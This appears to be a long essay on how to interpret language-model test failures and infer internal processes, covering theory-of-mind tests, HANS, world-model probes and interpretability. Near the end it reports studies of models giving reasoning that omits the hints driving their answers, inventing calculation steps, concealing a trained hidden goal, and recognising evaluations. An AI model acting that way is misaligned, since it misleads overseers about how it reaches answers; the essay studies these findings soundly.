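A language model can fail a test of an ability it has, just as a student who knows a subject well can panic and fail the exam. Researchers usually overlook this possibility, according to Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, though they recognize that a model can pass without having the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a failure always means a missing ability "auxiliary oversight". They also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", which means denying that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people. An example would be denying that a model can add because it uses an unfamiliar method, even though that method is general.

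A model may fail a test of an ability it has because the task also requires some unrelated skill, or because the model doesn't get enough computation. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that can refine its internal state as many times as the tester allows. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds it preferred "jars", but after more rounds it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". Memorised answers can also cause failures. Some small networks had already learned a general method for clock arithmetic but kept making mistakes on new sums until further training removed the answers they had memorised.

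In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) describe two opposing views. Chaz Firestone (2020) holds that comparing people and machines fairly requires carefully controlling the conditions for both. Roni Katzir (2023) writes of language models that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy take him to mean that a person can recover from a slip given more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long it has. The glow-stick example is evidence against this view, as is the fact that many models do better at higher reasoning effort.

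Defending a model that fails a test is difficult because one can always "spin stories" about why it failed, as Ullman (2023) puts it in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He thinks researchers should start by assuming that a model lacks the ability, and that one revealing failure can outweigh many passes. If a machine gets 100 problems like 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it scores 99% but probably hasn't learned to multiply.

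Most people who can multiply would fail to work out 213 × 261 if they had to answer immediately in their heads. Giving them pen and paper would show whether they can multiply, because paper is little help to someone who can't. To blame a model's failure on the test conditions rather than a missing ability, we need similar evidence that the model succeeds when given help that would be of little use without the ability.

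Millière and Rathkopf argue that a failure can be blamed on an extra demand only if that demand lowers performance and is separate from the ability being tested. They apply these conditions to a dispute over letter puzzles, such as one where ABC changes to ABE, so MNO should change to MNQ. Models that matched people on such puzzles did worse when Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which models do badly without a program to help. This explanation can be tested by having a program do the counting and checking whether the models' performance recovers.

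### Asking about a sentence

Answering questions about language is a different skill from using it. To test a model's grammar, a tester can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The tester can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences.

Hu and Levy tested six models, all versions of Flan-T5, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, both by prompting them with questions and by comparing the probabilities they assigned to words or sentences. The tests used 735 pairs of sentences for grammar and 395 for plausibility (for example, an archer releasing an arrow or an interview), and also covered predicting the last word of a sentence. Models nearly always scored higher when probabilities were compared. The results of the two methods also agreed less when the prompt was less like continuing a text. Hu and Levy conclude that a model that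 fails a prompted test may still have the grammatical knowledge.

Probabilities may also understate what a model has learned. He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, trained a simple classifier to tell good sentences from bad ones using only a model's internal state. On syntax, the classifier scored 97%, the models' prompted answers scored 56.1%, not much better than guessing, and probabilities scored in between. Training the models to follow instructions improved their prompted answers about grammar but hardly changed the classifier's score.

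The classifier's success doesn't mean that the models use this information. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can sometimes detect a feature in a network even when that feature contributes little to the network's output. Probabilities are safer evidence because the model uses them to generate text.

The right method depends on the claim. If a school wants a model to mark essays, a model that can't correctly answer which of two sentences is better has failed at the job, even if it assigns the better one a higher probability.

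### Writing an answer or choosing one

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) examines whether extra demands hurt weaker models most, as they do young children. Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on an easier and a harder form of each task. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the harder form, the model had to write the price of the coat. In the easier form, the researchers only checked whether the model gave the correct answer ($1.50) a higher probability than the tempting one ($3).

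The gap between the two forms tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for digit puzzles, grammar and word prediction, but not for trick problems like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank also tested one model on two of the tasks throughout its training, and the ability appeared earlier on the easier form.

Guessing may account for part of the gap. A model that knows nothing will choose correctly between two prices about half the time, but will almost never write the correct price by luck. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% in both forms, and its trend was only just significant (p = 0.046). Choosing also isn't always easier than writing. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, GPT-4 did very badly at choosing summaries when the wrong options had subtle errors.

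Hu and Frank acknowledge that their idea of an extra demand is informal. Without a stricter definition, someone determined to defend a model could call any difficult part of a task an extra demand.

### Practice for people, none for models

Sometimes a model does worse than people because the people had more help. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues (2022) in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant nouns in nested sentences, such as the one in the first section about the letter, the clerk and the mayor. The people had instructions, training and feedback, while the models had only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen.

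The examples may have taught the models the skill during the test. But the training may also have taught it to the people, so this objection does not justify helping only one group.

### The popcorn bag

The best-known dispute over such failures concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The usual test is a story in which a character's belief is out of date. In a 1983 version by Wimmer and Perner, a boy called Maxi is out playing when his mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) recount in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* that none of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard as the place Maxi would look, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

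Michal Kosinski gave language models stories that test theory of mind. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. When GPT-3.5 had to complete "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) report in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that GPT-4 later solved 75% of his tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski argued that either the models had acquired theory of mind or the tests do not measure it.

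Ullman then made small changes to the story. The right answer was now popcorn, or at least not chocolate, but GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate":

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

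These were single stories given to one model, and some of the results were fragile. In one story, Sam was delighted to find the transparent bag. When Ullman asked what she loves eating, GPT-3.5's more likely answer was "popcorn", by 58% to 36%. In an earlier version of the paper, the more likely answer was "chocolate", apparently because the prompt contained an accidental double space.

People don't find all these changes trivial either. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), 757 people tried altered stories of this kind and failed on half of the alterations, and models did worse. Ullman, writing with Hu and Sosa, later accepted that such changes can add unrelated demands, such as reasoning about transparent materials.

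In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues tested this explanation and several others one at a time. They gave each model 14 stories about a mislabelled transparent container and asked 20 times per story which of two foods the character loves, so guessing would score 50%.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
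| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She also recognises what the container says | not tested | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, but adding that the character recognises the contents raised GPT-4's score to 90%. Judging by the controls in the last two rows, extra length alone explains little of this gain, but mentioning something in the character's mind could explain about half. The other half seems to depend on her recognising the food, so GPT-4 apparently often failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container will know what it holds.

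This probably does not excuse GPT-4's failure. Understanding that people know what they see is arguably part of theory of mind, and the sentence that helped nearly gives away the answer. The experiment shows where the model went wrong, but not that its theory of mind was intact. Pi and colleagues similarly conclude that the models do more than match patterns but fall short of robust, human-like theory of mind.

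### The new curtains

Strachan and colleagues found stronger evidence that another failure may not reflect a missing ability. In one of their stories, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The test asks whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the answer scored as correct is "no". GPT-4 did worse than people on such stories, while LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, was almost perfect.

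GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered that the speaker did know in only 2 of 349 responses. Nearly all their errors were replies that the story gave too little information. Strachan and colleagues therefore asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker, Lisa, knew or didn't know. A model that couldn't work out what Lisa knew should still fail, one that couldn't decide between the possibilities should call them equally likely, and one that was only being cautious should now answer correctly. GPT-4 got every question right.

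A model that always assumes ignorance would also get every question right, so the researchers wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker seemed not to know, seemed to know, or gave no hint either way. GPT-4's answers changed in the right direction, and it was unsure most often when there was no hint (42 times out of 90). LLaMA2-70B answered much the same whether the speaker seemed to know or gave no hint. So GPT-4 had the ability despite its earlier failure, and LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score probably came largely from a tendency to assume ignorance.

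GPT-4's cautious reply was also defensible, since the story never says what Lisa knew.

### What the word "thinks" does

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models, including base models, on 192 stories. In half of the stories, a character is away when somebody moves an object, so she should expect it in the old place. In the other half, she watches the move and should expect the object in the new place. The last sentence describes her either thinking the object is somewhere or going to get it. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave the two locations, so the models didn't have to interpret a question.

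The next table, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows how often the base versions of the OLMo 2 model chose the old place. A perfect model would choose it 100% of the time when the character missed the move and 0% of the time when she saw it.

| Parameters | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
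| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

The 13-billion-parameter model gave better evidence of tracking what the character knows with the wording that produced the lower score. On false beliefs, it scored 94% with "thinks" and only 54%, which looks like guessing, with "goes to get". But whether the character saw the move changed its answers by 44 percentage points with "goes to get", compared with 13 with "thinks". With "thinks", the model mostly chose the old place even when the character had watched the move, which a test using only false beliefs would not show.

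This probably happens because people often say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when Bo may not have gone, so models learn to connect "thinks" with being wrong. Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions weakened the effect of "thinks", while training for reasoning strengthened it.

A model may also fail these stories because it has a general problem with outdated information, rather than a specific problem with reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that the model Qwen2.5-14B uses many of the same internal components for out-of-date beliefs, out-of-date photographs and Python variables that keep an old value. A tester can check for a general problem by replacing the character's belief with an out-of-date photograph.

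Games avoid the familiar stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played 150 rounds as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, against a computer-controlled employer that chose whether to inspect and adapted to the player. GPT-5 did about as well as people. Three other models did worse, but they improved when the prompt made them predict the employer's choice first. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, roughly the human level, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 14.2 to 22.4.

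When a model improves with help, that doesn't necessarily show it had the ability the help was supposed to bring out. GPT-4.1 predicted its opponent better than chance, so it may well have had an ability that it wasn't using, but Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, so its higher payoff can't have come from reading its opponent well.

### When the test is wrong

Some failures are caused by flaws in the test. The audit of Humanity's First Exam discarded nearly half of the question families, and about 40% of the failures that Cho and colleagues checked were false alarms. The questions in these cases were newly written or automatically altered, and established exams may well have fewer errors.

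Even a few wrong gold answers make a single failure weaker evidence against a good model than against a poor one. Suppose that 30 of a test's 1,000 gold answers are wrong, and that a model's answers never match them. A model that gets 70% of the other 970 questions right will be marked wrong on 321 questions, and only 9% of those failures will be due to wrong gold answers. A model that gets 99% of the 970 right will be marked wrong on about 40 questions, and three quarters of those failures will be due to wrong gold answers.

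Ambiguity is harder to find than a wrong gold answer. Any detail in a written story can seem to matter, like the small kiwis in the arithmetic problem. If a story about a transparent bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste the contents, a reader may suspect that she has to rely on the label. Hu, Sosa and Ullman point out that such details are less of a problem when psychologists act out the stories for children with dolls.

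### What to do after a failure

Suppose a model answers that Sam believes the transparent bag contains chocolate. The steps below start with the checks that could make the others unnecessary.

| Step | What to run | If the result is good | If it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give several people the same question and instructions | They agree with the gold answer, so the question is probably sound | They disagree, so the question needs repair before it can count against a model |
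| 2 | Repeat the question ten times, then try several wordings | The model passes more often than guessing would explain, so it is unreliable rather than incapable | The error is lasting |
| 3 | Raise the reasoning effort | The model needed more computation | Lack of computation is a less likely cause |
| 4 | Offer two options in both orders, ask which is likelier, or compare probabilities | The answer format or caution hid the ability | The format is probably not to blame |
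| 5 | Add the examples and practice that people received | The model had not understood the task | Unequal preparation doesn't explain the failure |
| 6 | Remove one suspected obstacle at a time, and compare each change with a control of similar length | The model passes only without the obstacle, which therefore caused the failure | The model fails both versions, so that excuse fails, or passes both, so something else in the wording mattered |
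| 7 | Write new, simple questions that need the same ability in other settings | The weakness is narrow | The ability is probably missing |

After a pass at steps 3 to 6, the tester also needs to try a version with the opposite answer. If the model now answers "popcorn" for the transparent bag, it should still answer "chocolate" when the bag is opaque. If it answers "popcorn" both times, the tester has only changed which answer the model gives by habit.

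The tester should list the suspected obstacles before step 6 and explain why each is separate from the ability, because someone who tries enough useless changes will eventually find one that seems to work. Pi and colleagues registered their main comparisons in advance, but they thought of the two controls afterwards and said so. An obstacle proposed afterwards can still be real, but it needs to be tested on new stories.

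## Can behaviour alone show how a model reaches its answers?

Behaviour alone can rule out some explanations of how a model reaches its answers, but it can't narrow them down to one, because several different processes could have produced the same answers, however many questions a tester asks.

Suppose one program stores the answers to all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, and another adds column by column, carrying where necessary. Both give the same answers to those sums, so telling them apart requires a sum outside the table, such as 123 + 456. But a program that gets 123 + 456 right may just have a bigger table. A third program, which adds by counting up one at a time, would give the same answers as the second for sums of any size, though it would take much longer. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

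### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) extends the table to whole conversations. He imagines a machine built to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible typed conversations is finite. A vast team of programmers writes down every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

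This machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays chess.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine, and Block's own arithmetic supports it. He assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, a number he admits is arbitrary, and that an hour-long test uses 100 of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

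Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a machine that looks up its replies in a table of stored conversations could pass a Turing test. He estimates that speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice, so each extra second of conversation makes the table about 100,000 times bigger. Even a machine that stored one bit in the smallest physically meaningful volume would last only 27 seconds. A machine the size of the universe could store enough for 37 seconds, but signals would take billions of years to cross it. With a trillion bits per cubic centimetre and a radius of one mile, the machine would last 5.6 seconds.

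Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Someone could add to the definition that the machine must not need an impossibly large table. Block points out that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine.

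Both sides seem right, because they answer different questions. Block shows that sensible conversation does not amount to intelligence by definition. Shieber shows that a real machine that keeps up a long conversation on any subject is not using Block's table, so behaviour can be excellent evidence against that particular process.

It is less clear what else such behaviour excludes. Block suggests that a smaller table plus some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the table must be exhaustive and that vaguely imagined tricks don't count. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) describes a more ambitious reply, that a compact program could pass the test only if it had concepts and could learn and reason, since nothing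 else would explain how it could be so small. He finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it.

The size argument also applies to language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so no model can have stored a reply to each. But a model can still have stored the answers to popular questions, as the altered riddles showed. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a model recalled a particular answer than whether the whole model is a lookup table.

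### Sentences that separate two explanations

Behaviour is more informative when the tester has specific explanations in mind and can find questions on which those explanations predict different answers. Pfungst did this with the horse Clever Hans by hiding the number from the questioner.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI, a standard collection of such questions. McCoy and colleagues suspected that it was using a shortcut, answering "implied" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. In MNLI's training data, this rule was right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261.

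They therefore built a test set called HANS from sentences like these:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Word overlap predicts | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | Implied | Implied |
| The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | Implied | Not implied |
| The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | Implied | Not implied |
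| If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | Implied | Not implied |

HANS has 30,000 pairs, and the shortcut gives the right answer for exactly half of them. BERT and three other models were nearly always right on that half, but mostly scored below 10% on the other half. A model that couldn't do the task and guessed would score about 50%, so scores near zero are strong evidence that the models were following a wrong rule.

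The sentences were not too hard for people. Three linguists got 97% right, and crowd workers got 76%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, so word overlap probably did not cause their mistakes.

The shortcut doesn't account for everything BERT did. BERT scored 0% on swaps like the one with the doctors and the lawyer, but 49% on sentences that began with "if" or a similar word, like the one in the last row. One of the other models ignores word order by design, so its failure on swaps could be predicted without a test.

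McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and most of the models did very well on HANS. But when they left passive sentences that do imply the second sentence out of the added examples, BERT got none of those right in testing. It had probably learned from the remaining passives that a passive sentence never implies the second one. A model that passes HANS has therefore avoided a particular wrong rule, but it may be following a different one.

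These models date from 2019 or earlier, so their scores are not evidence of how current models perform. The method is still useful whenever a tester can specify exactly which wrong rule to look for.

### Directions around Manhattan

A tester can also check whether a model's answers fit the *right* process. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that gives good directions has learned something equivalent to a street map.

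Three language models were trained from scratch only on routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The first model learned from the shortest routes. The second learned from routes that were shortest when some streets were counted as longer or shorter than they are, to imitate traffic. The third learned from routes that wandered at random.

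The models looked very good when Vafa and colleagues asked them for routes between new pairs of places. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first model's were the shortest possible. Nearly every next turn was legal. A simple classifier could also identify the current intersection from the models' internal states more than 90% of the time.

But legal moves can be weak evidence that a program has a map of the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a tester has to check longer sequences of moves to find out whether a program distinguishes them.

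Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole continuations, counting one as allowed if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. They used two tests:

- **Same place.** Two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, so every continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The score is the share of cases in which the model allows nothing after the first route that it rules out after the second.
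- **Different places.** Two routes differ in where they have got to or where they are going, so some continuations are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model respects. Precision is the share of the differences the model makes that are real.

The same-place test has the "if P, then Q" form from the first section.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Same place | Different places, precision | Different places, recall |
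|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

(The first column is rounded. No model was perfect.)

They then added detours. At each step there was a fixed chance that the software would replace the model's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These are the percentages of routes that were still valid:

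| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 tokens. In the 1% column, where each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, a route of 40 turns has a 33% chance of at least one. The first model's score fell by 30 points, so a single detour seems to have made it fail on nearly every route where one occurred.

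Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Their software kept the real intersections and added an imaginary street only when a route could not be explained otherwise. The map for the model trained on random routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone did not explain the model's distorted map.

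That model had an incoherent implied map, but it was the one that handled detours well, reaching the destination 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. An incoherent map may therefore be good enough for most driving, and the different-places scores predicted the trouble with detours better than the picture of the map did.

All of these tests used only the models' outputs, but by examining carefully chosen behaviour they revealed a fault that the classifier had missed. The classifier used the models' internal states, and its results had suggested that those states represented the models' location.

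Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it passed the equivalent of the same-place test only 21% of the time.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Looking inside a model can distinguish processes that give the same answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95.

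When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school: add the 6 and the 9, then carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing them. The school method and Claude's own method both give 95, and even their mistakes might look alike, since forgetting to carry gives 85 and a rough estimate that was slightly too low could do the same.

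*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a stand-in for the model, built from 30 million "features" that each tend to respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or rhyming with "it". The researchers trace which features influence the answer to a given prompt. They then test the resulting hypothesis about the original model by changing the features there and observing the effect.

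For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised the whole sentence. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is a controlled-input test with the change made inside the model, and it shows that Claude used the state to reach the answer. But they also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so Claude seems to both reason and recall when answering this question.

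This evidence is strong because it comes from an intervention. A classifier can find information in a network that the network doesn't use, which Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Changing the information and observing the model's answer shows whether the model uses it.

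In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) define a model as competent at a task to the extent that its answers change when researchers alter its internal representation of properties the task depends on, and stay the same when they alter its representation of other properties. They tested this definition only on BERT and a similar model.

Internal evidence can also be useful without an intervention if it predicts behaviour. A model might assign equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used classifiers to estimate how well each belief holds up alongside other statements that the model doesn't reject. They measured a belief's stability as the share of those statements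 that leave its probability above a threshold. They then compared beliefs that a model held about equally strongly, challenging the model repeatedly in conversation. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

### How much researchers can see inside

Tools for examining a model's internals still miss most of what happens there. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. The substitute model they analyse also copies the original imperfectly, and in 2025 understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

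These gaps make it hard to show that a process is absent. In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude had chosen a rhyme before starting the line that would end with it. In the other half, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the tool may have missed the plan.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that tracing the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning would require a better method and better ways of interpreting its results, perhaps with help from AI. For now, evidence from inside a model can settle some narrow questions, such as whether Claude used Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer "Austin", but not most questions about how a model works.

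### Does written reasoning fill the gap?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading that text seems to be a much easier way to study how they reach their answers, though it can leave out what decided the answer. It is still better evidence than Claude's account of its addition, because a model can use reasoning that it writes beforehand, and Claude wrote that account after it had the answer.

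Researchers can test this by planting a hint:

1. Ask a question without the hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

The first two steps are an ordinary controlled-input test. If models switch to the hinted answer much more often than chance would explain, the hint must have influenced them, regardless of their stated reasoning.

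In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added hints to questions they gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. One hint was a remark that the user thought a certain answer was right. Another was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always A. Hints towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the hints and usually gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

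Models trained to reason at length did better, but they still usually failed to mention the hints that changed their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic, used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Hint tests probably exaggerate how often written reasoning fails to show how a model reached its answer on harder tasks. A model that takes its answer from a hint doesn't need the reasoning it writes, whereas one doing a long calculation may need every step. Testers can check whether a model depends on its written reasoning by altering it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then looked at whether the final answer changed. The models relied heavily on their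 written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

Anthropic's tools can sometimes directly reveal when a model has invented the steps it wrote down. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it had written, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of that calculation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to that answer.

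A model's answers may also fail to reveal its goal. Anthropic studied a version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to suit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. This version tended not to reveal the goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features for it inside the model.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, so good behaviour in an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary use.

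### Does understanding require particular inner processes?

Philosophers disagree about how much the process matters, even when it is known. At one extreme, Aaronson recounts, John Searle holds that if his best friend turned out to have a microchip in place of a brain, the friend had never been a person. At the other, Michael Dummett wrote in 1976 that a robot that behaved like a speaker of a language in every essential way would know the language as much as a person does, however different its insides.

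Dummett's view doesn't make testing easy, because it depends on how the robot would respond to anything anyone might say to it, as well as on how it actually behaves. A test can only sample those possible responses. The taxi models, for example, would have seemed to know Manhattan if nobody had tested them with detours.

Block thinks some processes, like his machine's, rule out intelligence, but no particular process is necessary for it. If Martians talked, traded and wrote scientific papers as we do, he says, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. On this view, Claude's odd way of adding does not count against its intelligence, but using a memorised table of sums would.

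Other philosophers look for something more specific than "not a table". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether models use representations, internal stand-ins for things. He proposes four conditions that are enough for a state inside a system to represent something:

- It carries information about the thing.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it allows the system to behave reliably towards the thing even when conditions change a little.
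- The state is part of the mechanism that causes this behaviour.

The experiment with Texas and California provides the kind of evidence needed for the second and fourth conditions, while controlled-input tests are a good way to check the third. Yetman argues that language models use representations in at least some cases, but he leaves open whether this gives them beliefs or understanding.

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that even an accurate internal model of how things change would not be enough for human-level understanding. One of their examples, borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one domino never falls. Someone who tracked every domino could say that it stayed up because none of its neighbours fell, while someone who understands the machine would say it was because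 641 is prime.

Gupta and Pruthi make the same point about proofs. Someone can check that every step of a proof is valid without understanding the proof. A person who understands it can also pick out the key step, explain why it was a natural thing to try, and summarise the overall strategy. They claim only that tracking states and the rules for changing them doesn't amount to this kind of understanding, not that AI models are incapable of it.

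If that is what understanding a proof involves, a tester can ask a model to do those things without knowing anything about its internal states. As with other familiar questions, the model could have learned the explanation of a famous proof from a textbook, so the tester would have to use a new proof, or change an old one so that a different step becomes the important one.
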